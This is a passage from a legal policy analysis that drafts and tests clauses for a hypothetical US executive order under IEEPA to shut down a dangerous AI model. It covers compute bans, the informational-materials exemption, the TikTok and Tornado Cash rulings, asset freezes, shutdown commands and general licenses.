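Defenders of the order can reply that it is meant to delay the operator and raise its costs. In the example, tests showed that people with little skill could use the model to break into hospital computer systems, and most of those people depend on the public service. To restore that service abroad, the operator has to find thousands of chips at short notice, probably pay more for them, and persuade a host to accept a customer that Washington has just called a national emergency. Even a week's delay would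 let hospitals repair the weaknesses that the tests exposed and give diplomats time to call the governments of likely host countries. Some of those governments might help. Malaysia's trade ministry said in November that the country would not let itself be used to get around export controls.

I think the reply succeeds if officials use the delay to warn the hospitals and call the other governments. Otherwise, the same danger returns a week later, on servers that American officials can't inspect.

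### Draft wording

These clauses are illustrations, like the earlier ones. Each version of the order includes only the wording for its own operator in the foreign-interest clause.

The prohibition could read: "From the signing of this order, no person subject to United States jurisdiction may supply compute, directly or indirectly, for running the designated model or making another model from it, if a foreign country or national has any interest in the compute, the weights, or a contract for the compute or the service. This applies to existing contracts and to compute supplied through a reseller or a company the person controls."

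**Foreign interest.**

- **Operator A:** "[Operator], a foreign company, has an interest in every account listed in the annex."
- **Operator B:** "Foreign customers have an interest in the compute that serves them. A host shall treat a server running the designated model as serving them unless [operator] shows that it does not."
- **Operator C:** No truthful wording is available.

**Compute.** "'Compute' means chips, servers, storage and cloud services, including managed platforms. It does not include electricity or ordinary internet access."

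**Duties of the host.** "A host that supplies compute covered by this section through an account listed in the annex shall:

1. immediately prevent anyone from copying the weights out of that account or starting new servers in it;
2. disconnect the designated model from its users within one hour of receiving this order;
3. stop every server running the designated model within four hours;
4. preserve the weights, logs and account records; and
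5. report to the Secretary within 24 hours what it has stopped and what it could not identify."

**Doubtful cases.** "If a host cannot tell whether a server covered by this section is running the designated model, it shall stop the server until [operator] shows that it is not. The host shall keep [operator]'s other services running where it can separate them. Storing the weights without running them does not violate this section."

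**Other suppliers.** "A supplier whose accounts are not in the annex violates this section only if it knows, or has reason to know, that its compute is running the designated model or making another model from it."

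## Prohibiting transfers of weights and access to the model

The ban on compute can take the designated model off one company's servers, but the weights still exist, and users will go wherever the model next appears. The obvious next step is to prohibit people from transferring the weights or using the model. The main obstacle is IEEPA's exemption for information and informational materials, also called the Berman Amendment. Two federal judges relied on it in 2020 to block President Trump's ban on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. That ban included a prohibition on internet hosting, so the exemption could also be used to block the compute clause.

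### Sending, publishing and querying

A clause that banned "transferring or providing access to the designated model" would cover three different acts.

| Act | What a ban would prevent | What a ban would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the weights to a chosen recipient | A new operator running the model somewhere else | Copies that recipients already have |
| Publishing the weights | Anyone in the world downloading and altering the model | Copies people downloaded before the page came down |
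| Letting people query a model whose weights stay on the operator's servers | Attacks by people who depend on the public service | Anyone who holds the weights |

Sending or publishing the weights does lasting damage. A user cut off by the host in the first hour can no longer run the model, but someone who received the weights in that hour can keep them for years and train away the safeguards. But cutting off queries matters more on the first day, because most people can reach the model only through the operator's public service.

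A ban on publishing the weights, however, is legally riskier than a ban on queries. The government can defend a ban on queries as a ban on a commercial service, while a ban on publishing looks a lot like stopping a book at the border. If one clause covered all three acts, a judge who objected to the publishing ban might suspend the whole clause.

### The informational-materials exemption

Section 1702(b)(3) of the U.S. Code denies the president any power to "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" the import or export of information or informational materials. It applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission" and covers commercial dealings. Its examples include publications, films, photographs, compact disks, artworks and news wire feeds. OFAC's definition, which FindLaw reproduces, adds "other information and informational articles".

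Congress passed the exemption on August 23, 1988, and widened it on April 30, 1994, according to the source notes in the United States Code's *Presidential authorities* (2000). Officials had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries, and the Treasury had restricted how Americans could pay for informational materials from Cuba. The government had defended such measures as side effects of a trade embargo, and Congress included the word "indirectly" to end that defense. The 1994 amendment added compact disks, CD-ROMs and the phrase about format. Its conference report described the intended scope as broad and tied it to information that the First Amendment protects.

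There are two exceptions, both only for exports. One covers acts the Espionage Act prohibits, such as passing defense secrets to a foreign government. That would help with a model containing classified material, but probably not with an ordinary commercial one.

The other exception covers items that export law already controls for national security, or for certain foreign-policy reasons. If Commerce controlled the weights for one of those reasons, the exemption might not apply to an IEEPA ban on exporting them. But the exception's current text in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §1702* refers to sections 4604 and 4605 of title 50, which Congress repealed in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A court might well read the reference as covering the newer law, since the exception would otherwise cover very little. The operator would argue that Congress could have updated the reference but didn't.

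Unlike the exemption for donations, the exemption for information has no override for a serious emergency, so a finding that a model is dangerous does not remove it.

### Finished works and works made to order

OFAC reads the exemption as protecting only works that exist at the time of the deal. Under its Iran sanctions, an American may import a finished Iranian film but may not pay an advance for one that hasn't been shot. The rule also excludes services that help to market, produce or create informational materials. It makes an exception for prepaid subscriptions to widely circulated magazines, even though these cover issues that don't exist yet.

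In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia accepted OFAC's distinction. It held that the government can't restrict mass-produced materials but can restrict ones that a seller makes to a particular buyer's specifications.

That decision is now less useful to the government because the court deferred to OFAC's reading of the statute, and the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024 in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. Judges in other courts will now decide for themselves what Congress meant. Before *Loper Bright*, one judge in the TikTok litigation called part of OFAC's rule unreasonable because it would let the government restrict every marketing service, even when the real aim was to suppress what the service marketed.

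### Are weights information?

The operator has a decent argument from the text that the exemption covers weights. Weights are numbers in a file, and the exemption applies regardless of format. It covers CD-ROMs, which a person can't read by eye either. The weights are also complete before anyone sends them, and every recipient gets an identical copy, so under OFAC's distinction they resemble a published book more than a commissioned one.

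The government would reply that weights are a tool. The Institute for Law & AI describes them as purely functional, because they tell a computer what to do and humans can't read or interpret them. People eventually read, watch or listen to everything on Congress's list. A computer that opens a CD-ROM of an encyclopedia displays the encyclopedia, but when it runs a model's weights, it produces new text and the weights themselves never become readable.

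The exception for controlled exports makes this harder for the government. Congress would hardly have needed to exclude technical material that export law controls if technical material were never "information". OFAC's definition in its narcotics sanctions, *OFAC 31 CFR 536.306*, limits that exclusion by reference to items that are "not publicly available" under the export rules. This suggests that the Treasury expected some technical items to count as informational unless excluded. The government could answer that Congress had in mind blueprints and manuals, which engineers can read, unlike model weights.

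The government probably has the better argument when the operator has kept the weights secret. Congress wanted to protect the exchange of ideas across borders, and a private transfer of a secret file to an affiliate contributes very little to that exchange. The government's argument is weaker for published weights, because researchers around the world study and build on them. But no court has decided either question, so a judge with three days to rule on a stop order would have no precedent to follow.

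### Are a model's answers information or a service?

An answer about Canadian tax law is information in any ordinary sense of the word. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June 2026 shutdown, argues in its complaint that a model's answers are informational materials, as Harvard Law Review notes.

The government would argue that the operator sells a service. The model writes each answer on request and to the user's requirements, which is very close to made-to-order work. OFAC already bans some cloud-based services to Russia under IEEPA. But calling something a service doesn't remove the exemption. According to an ACLU brief (2025), the government itself emphasized in litigation over sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor that its ban on "services" could not stop the transmission of informational materials. The ACLU's *Plaintiffs Notice of Supplemental Authority*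 (2026) reports that a court in a related case went further in 2026 and treated the services ban as a restriction on speech.

The exemption covers only imports and exports, so the location of the model and its users may matter more than the label. If Operator A runs its model in Virginia, an answer to a user in Ohio crosses no border, while an answer to a user in Toronto is an export. If Operator A moves its service to Frankfurt, every answer to a user in the United States becomes an import.

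The exemption is a bigger obstacle to an order against Operator B than to one against Operator A. Operator A's foreign ownership gives the president power over the whole service, including the American traffic that the exemption doesn't cover. For Operator B, the clearest foreign interest is in the contracts with foreign customers, and the exemption may protect the answers sent to those customers.

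IEEPA also protects personal communications that transfer nothing of value. In the TikTok case, the court held that the value has to pass between the people communicating, so a platform's advertising revenue doesn't count. The operator of an AI model is arguably a party to the conversation. If so, a paid subscription is a transfer of value and falls outside the protection. Free users are harder to classify, and it is unclear whether a conversation with a machine is "personal".

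### The TikTok rulings

On August 6, 2020, President Trump relied on the 2019 emergency over communications technology to act against TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance. He told the Commerce Department to list the transactions it would prohibit. Commerce listed five:

- distributing or updating the app through an app store, from September 27
- internet hosting for the app, from November 12
- content delivery services, which speed up videos by storing copies near users, also from November 12
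- direct contracts to carry the app's internet traffic, from the same date
- using the app's code or functions in other software in the United States, from the same date

Commerce maintained that it was restricting only dealings between businesses and that users were still free to exchange whatever they liked. But those restrictions would have left TikTok without servers, so its more than 100 million American users could have exchanged little through the app.

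Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the app-store ban on September 27, 2020, a few hours before it was due to start. His opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* found that the videos, photographs and news on the app were informational materials. The government warned that this reading would put foreign data companies beyond the president's reach. Nichols thought there was "something to this argument" but found no support for it in the statute, which protects news wires even though a hostile government could exploit them too.

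Three people who made videos for the app had also sued in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. In their case, *Marland v. Trump* (2020), Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked all of Commerce's bans on October 30. On December 7, Nichols blocked the four bans he had earlier left in place. All three decisions were preliminary, and no appeals court ruled on them.

Both judges rejected the argument about business dealings because of the word "indirectly", but they understood the word differently.

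Beetlestone reasoned that a rule that never mentions information still regulates it indirectly if it stops people from exchanging it, unless the connection is merely tangential. She thought the bans clearly did this because they would cut Americans off from over 600 million users abroad. The government had also raised the question, under OFAC's rule, of whether TikTok videos "exist" before users post them. She declined to argue about that and focused on whether the bans threatened the wide exchange of information that Congress wanted to protect.

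In his December opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, Nichols used the government's goal to decide whether a rule regulates information indirectly. It does if controlling information is one of its aims and it pursues that aim by a roundabout route, such as banning hosting. If the rule aims at something else, any harm to information is incidental, and IEEPA allows the rule. He took this test from *Walsh v. Brady*, a 1991 case in which a businessman couldn't travel to Cuba to arrange imports of political posters. The court upheld the travel ban because its purpose was to deprive Cuba of hard currency.

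Nichols illustrated the difference with the *New York Times*. If the newspaper smuggled drugs alongside its papers, the government might be able to shut it down under IEEPA for the smuggling. But the government could not shut it down to keep out Russian propaganda, even by telling banks and ink suppliers to stop dealing with it.

The government lost this test because of its own documents. The president's order and Commerce's memorandum listed Chinese propaganda among the threats, along with data that the memorandum described as text, images, video and audio. The government's lawyers later described the purpose more narrowly, but Nichols relied on what officials had written when they made the decision.

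### How a stop order would do under each test

A stop order has a good chance under Nichols's test because its goal, preventing break-ins at hospitals and power companies, resembles stopping the drug smuggling. But the whole file has to support that goal. A single memorandum warning that the model "spreads dangerous instructions" would be the operator's best evidence against the order.

Even if the government prepares its file carefully, the operator can point out that the code for a cyberattack is text. If the danger is that users read an answer and act on it, the government is trying to control information. The government's case is much stronger if the model itself connects to a hospital's network and breaks in. The testers should therefore record what the model did, and the president's finding should describe those actions.

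Beetlestone's test is much harder to pass. Shutting down a popular model would end an enormous exchange of text across borders, whatever the government's purpose. The government could argue that TikTok's users were communicating with each other, while a model's users mostly talk to a machine. It could also cite *Amirnazmi* again, since the model does write each answer to order. Neither argument is hopeless, but a service with several hundred million users looks more like TikTok than like a custom commission.

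The order has to be able to pass both tests, because an operator and its users can sue in different courts, as TikTok and its video makers did. In Pennsylvania, Judge Beetlestone required the plaintiffs to show only a reasonable chance of success, which in that court can be less than 50 percent.

### Weights that anyone can download

If the weights are already public, the government also has to show that there is property for IEEPA to act on. The closest case is *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit decided in 2024. It concerned Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, which is a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. The programs pool cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders can't easily trace each user's money.

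North Korean hackers used Tornado Cash to launder stolen funds, and OFAC blacklisted it in August 2022. But two years earlier, its developers had permanently given up control of at least 20 of its programs, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. After that, nobody could alter those programs or switch them off. Six users sued, and on November 26, 2024, the appeals court ruled in their favor.

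The court reasoned that property must be ownable and that an owner can normally exclude other people, but nobody could exclude anyone from these programs. OFAC pointed to its own definition of property, which includes contracts and services "of any nature". The court found that the programs were neither, and that everything in the definition was ownable. It also noted that the sanctions hadn't stopped the programs from running, so the North Koreans could still withdraw their money. The court suggested that Congress might want to update IEEPA for such technologies.

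The ruling doesn't help an operator that keeps its weights secret, because excluding everyone else from the weights makes them property in the court's sense.

Published weights look more like Tornado Cash, because the developer can't recall them or stop strangers from using them. But the developer may claim a copyright or attach a license, and the court accepted that copyrights are ownable (whether copyright protects weights is also unsettled). A second difference is more useful to the government. Tornado Cash runs by itself on a network that nobody controls, while weights have to run on a server that someone owns. A ban on running the model for customers therefore has property to act on even if nobody owns the weights.

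Where a foreigner has an interest in the dealing, a ban after publication could still cover several activities:

- **Running the model for others.** A company that rents servers and sells access to public weights has contracts, customers and compute.
- **Paid support.** Fine-tuning a public model for one client is made-to-order work under OFAC's rule, and the support contract is property.
- **New versions.** The developer still controls an improved version that it hasn't released.
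- **Download sites.** The site's hosting contract is property, but the exemption is at its strongest here, because the site gives everyone the same finished file.

A ban would do almost nothing to stop an American from running a downloaded copy on a home computer. The computer is American, and a foreign developer's free license is a weak basis for claiming a foreign interest in what happens on it. Export law wouldn't stop this either, since it generally excludes software published without restrictions.

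*Van Loon* binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but a judge elsewhere could find its reasoning persuasive. A stop order should be able to avoid that dispute by prohibiting services without restricting public files.

### The export control on weights that Commerce dropped

For a few months in 2025, Commerce had a general rule on exporting weights. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January of that year, mainly to control where advanced chips went. It also placed the first export restrictions on weights, for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains how they worked:

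| Destination | Rule for weights above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | No exports |
| The rest of the world | Only companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries could store the weights, in data centers that met strict security standards |
| Anywhere, if the weights were already public | No restriction |

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would repeal the rule, which it called "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Seven Republican senators had complained that the rule would push other countries toward cheap Chinese technology. Most of the political argument was about chips, but the repeal also covered the control on weights.

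The repeal also removed the simplest way around IEEPA's exemption. While the rule was in force, the government could have argued that the exemption didn't cover transfers abroad of weights above the threshold, because they were "otherwise controlled for export". When Commerce acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, its control list had no category for weights, so it had to act by sending a letter to one company.

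Weights in 2026 are therefore subject to several narrower controls, but to no general limit on sending a dangerous model abroad. Commerce can send an "is informed" letter about a particular model. Exporters need a license if they know that an item will help with certain weapons. Separate rules bar Americans from supporting those weapons programs, or military intelligence in certain countries, even when the support involves no export.

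A letter could still help the stop order. If Commerce sends one covering the same weights at hour 0, the government can argue that export law controls them and that the exemption no longer applies to their export. This argument is untested, and the outdated cross-reference in the exception is an obvious weakness. But a letter is quick to prepare, and it would restrict the transfer under export law even if the IEEPA argument failed.

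### Draft wording

These clauses are illustrations, and they keep as far from the exemption as they can.

**Purpose.** "This section is meant to stop the designated model from breaking into computers. It does not restrict information because of its subject or the views it expresses."

**Access.** "From the signing of this order, no person subject to United States jurisdiction may run the designated model for others, or connect it to users or to other computers, if a foreign country or national has any interest in the weights, the compute or the contract for the service."

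**Transfers.** "No person subject to United States jurisdiction may send unpublished weights of the designated model to anyone if a foreign country or national has, or would gain, any interest in them. This paragraph applies to exports only where export-control law also restricts them, and it does not apply to imports."

**Published copies.** "If anyone has published the weights, no person subject to United States jurisdiction may accept payment to adapt or support the designated model under a contract in which a foreign country or national has any interest."

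**Activities that remain lawful.** "This section does not prohibit:

1. keeping or sharing answers that the designated model gave before this order;
2. publishing research, test results or opinions about the designated model; or
3. publishing the weights, or downloading weights that someone has published."

**Separate prohibitions.** "Each prohibition in this section stands alone. If a court suspends one, the others remain in force."

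The clauses do different work against each operator:

- **Operator A:** The access clause covers the whole service, and the exemption is a serious problem only for customers abroad. The transfer clause also stops Operator A from moving its weights to a second American host, which involves no import or export.
- **Operator B:** The access clause covers foreign customers, where the exemption is strongest. The transfer clause covers a new version sent to the affiliate abroad, because the affiliate would gain an interest in it, but only if Commerce has also sent a letter.
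- **Operator C:** The access clause doesn't apply. The transfer clause would apply only if Operator C tried to send the weights to a foreigner, so it wouldn't stop the running model.

The largest concession is that this section doesn't prohibit publishing the weights. At hour 2, an engineer with a copy on a laptop could post them online without violating it, and nobody could undo the release. The host's duty to lock the operator's account makes publication harder, although the operator may object that the lock indirectly imposes a restriction the order avoids imposing directly. Commerce's letter may also require a license to post the weights, since posting unpublished data on the internet can count as an export. The affiliates of Operators A and B could still publish from abroad, because an American order doesn't bind them.

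The drafters could add a ban on publishing and hope it lasts a week. That week might be valuable, but the ban would make the spread of information one of the order's stated targets. Under Nichols's test, this could also invalidate the access clause, which is the part that protects the hospitals on the first day.

The draft also does not cover attack code that the model wrote before hour 0, so people who saved it can keep it and pass it on.

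## Freezing the operator's property, or barring only some dealings with it

An ordinary sanctions order targets a person or company, whereas the clauses on compute, weights and access deal with servers and files. OFAC adds a name to its blacklist, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, and everyone under US jurisdiction has to stop doing business with whoever is on it. According to OFAC's *Updating Provisions Related to Blocking and Other Actions Related to Specific Property* (2024), listing is the most common way the office uses its power. Officials in a hurry would probably think of it first. But unless they issued licenses at the same time, it would also bar the operator's American engineers from working when the government most needs them.

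### Three designs

| | Full blocking | Ban on listed dealings | Temporary block during an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal at hour 0 | Any dealing in any of the operator's property under US jurisdiction | New contracts for the model, payments for it, and updates that provide it | Dealing in the particular property that OFAC names |
| Who must act | Everyone under US jurisdiction who holds the operator's property or does business with it | The operator, its customers, payment companies and app stores | The bank, cloud host or other holder that receives OFAC's order |
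| How it ends | OFAC removes the operator from the list, or licenses particular dealings | The secretary narrows or lifts the ban | OFAC releases the property or blocks its owner |

Full blocking takes effect immediately (OFAC, 2002). If a New York bank holds $30 million for Operator A, the money stays at the bank and Operator A can't spend it. To end the block, Operator A can ask OFAC to reconsider its status, which can take a long time.

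OFAC has also used narrower bans. In 2014, it prohibited certain dealings in the debt and equity of companies in parts of the Russian economy, without freezing everything those companies owned.

A narrower ban may also require banks to return payments to the sender instead of freezing them. Executive Order 13608, a 2012 order against foreigners who evade sanctions, doesn't block their property. OFAC tells banks to reject wire transfers involving anyone listed under it, and to report them within 10 days. A customer who paid for the designated model by mistake at hour 3 would therefore get the money back under this kind of ban, but under a full block it would stay frozen.

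However, Executive Order 13608 also bars Americans from buying from or selling to the people it lists, and a bank needs OFAC's permission to let them use an account. For an operator that pays its staff from that account, this is hardly better than a freeze. The stop order should therefore list the specific dealings it bans, because a general ban can do much the same harm as a freeze.

A temporary block is most useful when nobody yet knows whose property something is. Suppose that at hour 6 a cloud host finds an encrypted file in a small Texas company's account that is about the right size to be a copy of the weights. OFAC can order the host to freeze the file while officials find out whose it is. Banks are already familiar with these orders, according to WorldECR (2024), but cloud hosts probably have much less practice with them.

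OFAC describes the temporary block as a step it takes while investigating whether to block someone, so the stop order has to state who could be blocked, even if the president doesn't intend to block anyone at hour 0. Section 1702 sets no time limit on an investigation, so the order should set one.

OFAC can also require the holder of frozen property to tell its customer about the freeze. That is sensible for a bank account, but if a host gave notice before locking the file, the customer might move or delete it.

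### How a freeze spreads

Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company is blocked if one or more blocked persons together own at least half of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company isn't on OFAC's sanctions list. Suppose Operator A owns 30 percent of an Ohio data-center company and Operator A's wholly owned subsidiary owns another 25 percent. Blocking Operator A would also block the Ohio company, even if officials didn't know about it.

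The rule extends a freeze from an owner to the companies it owns, but not from a company to its owner. If the same parent company owns both Operator A and the affiliate with the second copy of the weights, freezing Operator A does not freeze the affiliate. OFAC would have to block the affiliate by name.

Operator B is an American company, so IEEPA allows a freeze only of property in which a foreigner has an interest. Blocking one of its foreign shareholders would have very little effect on the model. OFAC explains that an American company isn't blocked if blocked persons own less than half of it. The company would only have to freeze their interests, such as their shares and dividends, and could go on serving the model to everyone else.

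Blocking Operator B's affiliate abroad would be more useful. The affiliate is plainly foreign, and Operator B could no longer send it money, compute or a new version of the weights without a license. The block would not extend to Operator B.

In practice, a freeze affects more companies than the 50 percent rule covers. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* describes March 2026 guidance in which OFAC told companies to look beyond formal ownership to "underlying practical and economic realities". OFAC had already penalized companies that relied on formal ownership. In June 2025, it fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm that had managed investments for a blocked Russian oligarch, Suleiman Kerimov, about $216 million. GVA had a legal opinion that the investing entity wasn't blocked because no blocked person owned half of it.

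The guidance also makes it harder to escape a freeze by selling a subsidiary at the last minute, since it treats a transfer close to the date of the freeze as a warning sign. But after penalties like GVA's, a careful bank will probably stop serving some companies that have done nothing wrong. A joint venture that makes school software could lose its bank account within a day because Operator A owns 45 percent of it.

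### Banks and app stores

Banks can apply a full block quickly because their software already checks payments against OFAC's list of names. A ban on payments for one model is harder to apply because a bank sees the payer, the recipient and the amount, but a $20 subscription to the designated model looks the same as a $20 subscription to the operator's photo editor. The order can help by listing the accounts that collect money for the model. If the operator sells the model and the photo editor in one subscription, the order should ban the whole payment until the operator sells them separately.

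An app store would probably respond to a full block by removing all the operator's apps and withholding the operator's share of sales. Under the narrower ban, it could remove only the app that provides the designated model. In either case, people who had already installed that app would still have it, and it would work until somebody stopped the servers.

A ban on updates also needs an exception. An update may be the quickest way to remove the model from an app on millions of phones, and the operator may need one to fix a security flaw in its other products.

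### The people who would have to stop work

The biggest practical danger of a full freeze is that it stops safety work along with everything else. OFAC's action against the Russian aluminum company Rusal, which it blocked along with several other companies on April 6, 2018, shows how this happens. According to OFAC's guidance, General License 12A allowed salaries, pensions and employees' own work for the blocked companies, among other things. Without a license, an American employee could not legally have done the job or been paid for it.

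On April 23, the Treasury gave companies until October to maintain or wind down their dealings with Rusal, and Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin cited "the impact on our partners and allies", according to Steptoe's *OFAC Issues General License Extending Wind Down Period for RUSAL Dealings* (2018). Rusal's accounts stayed frozen except for licensed uses. Winston & Strawn points out that General License 12A didn't allow exports from the United States to the blocked companies. A similar license for an AI operator could let its engineers keep working but stop an American supplier from sending them a new security tool.

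Suppose Operator A has 40 engineers in Seattle who know how to shut the service down without losing data. A full freeze with no licenses would force them to stop work as soon as it took effect. Their colleagues abroad could keep working, because the order doesn't bind them. The freeze would therefore leave the model with staff whom American officials can't question or supervise as they could the Seattle engineers.

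In the table below, the temporary block covers only the cloud account that holds the weights.

| Function | Full blocking, no licenses | Ban on listed dealings | Temporary block of one cloud account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying staff | Fails | Continues | Continues |
| American engineers' work on a safe shutdown | Fails | Continues | Fails if they need that account |
| Paying to store the weights and logs | Fails | Continues | Fails for that account |
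| Outside contractors who guard the weights | Fails | Continues | Continues outside that account |
| The operator's own investigation of misuse | Fails | Continues | Continues only with logs kept elsewhere |
| Unrelated products | Fail | Continue | Continue unless they use that account |

Some of these failures could make the model more dangerous. If the security contractor leaves, nobody may notice an intruder copying the weights. An engineer who has just lost their salary but still has a password might also copy them. A cloud host's billing system might delete an unpaid account, along with the operator's records of misuse. Rusal's case is good evidence for the problem with wages and work. But Rusal is an aluminum company and has no model weights, so the other risks are guesses about what would happen at an AI company.

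### A freeze does not switch the model off

Even a full freeze doesn't explicitly require anyone to stop the model. A bank freezes an account by leaving the money where it is. A cloud host that did the same might lock the operator out of its servers but leave the model running on them, with nobody allowed to touch it. A host with good lawyers would realize that it was still supplying a service to a blocked company and would stop. But the freeze alone sets no deadline for stopping the servers, and the lawyers might take a day to decide.

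If the operator owns its servers, there may be no outside host that can take the model offline. A freeze forbids the operator to use its machines but leaves it in control of them, and this operator has already refused to withdraw the model. The order therefore needs an explicit command to shut the model down.

The obvious words for that command are "direct and compel", from section 1702. President Carter used them when he settled the Iran hostage crisis in January 1981. The White House's *Executive Order 12278* (1981) "licensed, authorized, directed, and compelled" foreign branches of American banks to transfer Iranian money. Banks that had taken Iranian deposits to cover Iran's debts also had to reverse those transactions. The White House's *Direction to Transfer Certain Iranian Government Assets* (1981) used the same four words to require anyone under US jurisdiction who held Iranian property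 other than funds and securities to transfer it as Iran's government instructed.

An American company with a claim against Iran challenged the transfers in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*. It argued that IEEPA allowed the president only to freeze foreign property temporarily. The Supreme Court disagreed and refused to treat the statute's words "transfer", "compel" and "nullify" as meaningless (opinion on FindLaw).

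President Biden used the power in a similar way in February 2022, when he ordered American financial institutions to move the Afghan central bank's frozen property into one account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. He wrote to Congress that the order "compels the transfer" (White House, 2022).

All these orders moved property from one holder to another. None of them required anyone to switch off a machine, so the government would be asking a court to go beyond them by upholding a shutdown order. The August 2026 order on grid equipment comes closer, since it lets the energy secretary require that installed equipment be disconnected, but it is too recent to be much of a precedent.

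The government has a good textual argument that it can order a host to suspend an account or an operator to stop its model. Under 50 U.S.C. § 1702, the president can direct and compel not only transfers of property but also "withholding" it and "exercising any right, power, or privilege with respect to" it. A host that suspends an account withholds its servers and exercises a right under its hosting contract. An operator that stops its model exercises a power over its own weights.

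The operator would probably cite the February 2026 tariff ruling. As Faegre Drinker (2026) notes, the Supreme Court found no mention of tariffs in IEEPA's "lengthy list of powers", and the list doesn't mention shutdowns either. But the statute lets the president prohibit the "use" of property, and stopping a model ends a use of property. The safest clause would both prohibit running the model and compel the operator to stop it. If a judge rejected the command to stop it, the prohibition would still make it illegal for the operator to keep the model running.

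In *Dames & Moore*, the Court also held that IEEPA didn't let the president suspend Americans' lawsuits against Iran, because a lawsuit to establish liability isn't a dealing in property. It upheld the suspension on other grounds. By similar reasoning, the president can probably order a company to stop its servers but can't use IEEPA to order its engineers to work through the weekend, since their labor isn't foreign property. The government needs the engineers to stay willingly, which is a strong reason to let the operator pay them.

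### Which design to choose

The main arguments for full blocking are that it is simple and puts pressure on the operator. Officials need to name only the operator, and banks know how to carry out a freeze. The operator can't escape by relabeling a payment or moving a contract to a subsidiary it owns. A freeze also gives the operator a strong reason to negotiate. Rusal asked OFAC to remove it from the list within 17 days of being added. Pressure could be especially useful against Operator A, because an American order can't bind the affiliate abroad that holds the second copy of the weights. But 17 days is a long time for a hospital to wait, and an operator with most of its money and customers outside the United States may decide to do without the American market.

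A ban on listed dealings fits the danger better than a freeze does. The government can connect everything it prohibits to the designated model, but it would struggle to explain to a judge how freezing an unrelated product, such as a photo editor, reduces the danger. An American company whose property OFAC froze without warning could also raise a due-process claim. The main weakness of the narrower ban is that the drafters have to think of every dealing that matters, and they will probably miss some.

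The draft below uses the narrower ban and the shutdown command at hour 0, allows temporary blocks on particular property, and keeps a full freeze in reserve. Its clauses, like the earlier ones, are illustrations.

**Listed dealings.** "From the signing of this order, no person subject to United States jurisdiction may do any of the following if a foreign country or national has any interest in the property involved:

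1. sign, renew or extend a contract to sell or use the designated model;
2. make, process or collect a payment for using the designated model, including as part of a larger subscription; or
3. distribute an app or update that gives access to the designated model."

**Shutdown.** "If a foreign country or national has any interest in the weights, the compute or a contract for the service, no person subject to United States jurisdiction may run the designated model. The President directs and compels any such person who controls a running copy to stop it within four hours."

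**Work that may continue.** "This section does not prohibit:

1. paying [operator]'s staff;
2. paying for or doing work to stop the designated model, guard its weights, preserve records or investigate misuse; or
3. distributing an update that removes access to the designated model or repairs a security flaw."

**Property under investigation.** "The Secretary may block specific property for up to 14 days while investigating whether it includes the weights or belongs to a person whom the Secretary could block under this section. The holder shall secure the property before notifying its customer."

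The order can hold a freeze in reserve with this clause: "The Secretary may block all property of any foreign person who, after the signing of this order, runs the designated model or supplies its weights to anyone. No person subject to United States jurisdiction may transfer, pay, export, withdraw or otherwise deal in blocked property without a license."

The last sentence adapts the wording of President Biden's order on the Afghan central bank, as published by OFAC. The clauses apply differently to each operator:

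- **Operator A:** All of them apply. Its American engineers can keep working on the shutdown.
- **Operator B:** The ban on dealings covers its foreign customers. The shutdown command depends on the same disputed foreign interest as the compute clause. The Secretary could freeze the affiliate abroad, but not Operator B as a whole.
- **Operator C:** None of them applies, because no foreigner has an interest in its property.

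The main reason to hold back the full freeze is the copy abroad. The Secretary can threaten to freeze the affiliate's American property if it runs the model, but that threat works only while the operator still has something to lose. If the president froze everything at hour 0, Operator A would have much less reason to keep the second copy switched off.

If the order stops short of a freeze, an operator that knows one is possible can move its money out of American banks. The drafters should probably accept that risk, because Operator A can't use its bank balance to attack a hospital, and the order is meant to stop the model.

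## General licenses and wind-down periods

Some activity that the stop order forbids has to continue for a while. The cloud host needs a few hours to shut the designated model down without destroying evidence, testers need a working copy, and some hospitals may rely on software that runs on the model. Sanctions orders allow for this through licenses, which permit activity that the order would otherwise prohibit.

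### General and specific licenses

A general license is a published permission that anyone who meets its terms can use without applying. A specific license permits one applicant to carry out one transaction or set of transactions. The Treasury's rules in OFAC's *Licensing* require an applicant for a specific license to name everyone involved in the transaction, and set no deadline for a decision. If a thousand hospitals needed an exception on the first day, one general license could cover them all, while deciding a thousand applications might take months. Specific licenses are better for exceptions that depend on one applicant's circumstances, such as a hospital that needs longer than the rest.

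OFAC's *General License GG* (2026) shows the standard form on a single page. It permits transactions "ordinarily incident and necessary to the wind down" of dealings with a company called Karnakis and Karnakis, or with any company it owns at least half of, and a closing paragraph rules out everything else. OFAC signed the license on October 21, 2026, and it expired at 12:01 a.m. on November 20. Any payment to a blocked person had to go into a blocked account, so business partners could finish their deals without giving the company money it could spend.

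OFAC can publish a license in minutes by posting it on its website. The Federal Register prints it later; one license posted on December 4, 2025, was printed the following March. OFAC doesn't have to ask for public comments first, because the rules treat its work as foreign affairs. To amend a license, it issues a new version under the next letter of the alphabet, stating that the old one is "replaced and superseded in its entirety", as in General License 124B. It can also revoke a license at any time. A company that misses a required report may lose its permission, and its dealings can then count as violations.

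The stop order needs a sentence that allows for general licenses and wind-down periods. It could use the one in the August 2026 order on grid equipment, which applies the prohibitions except where a license provides otherwise.

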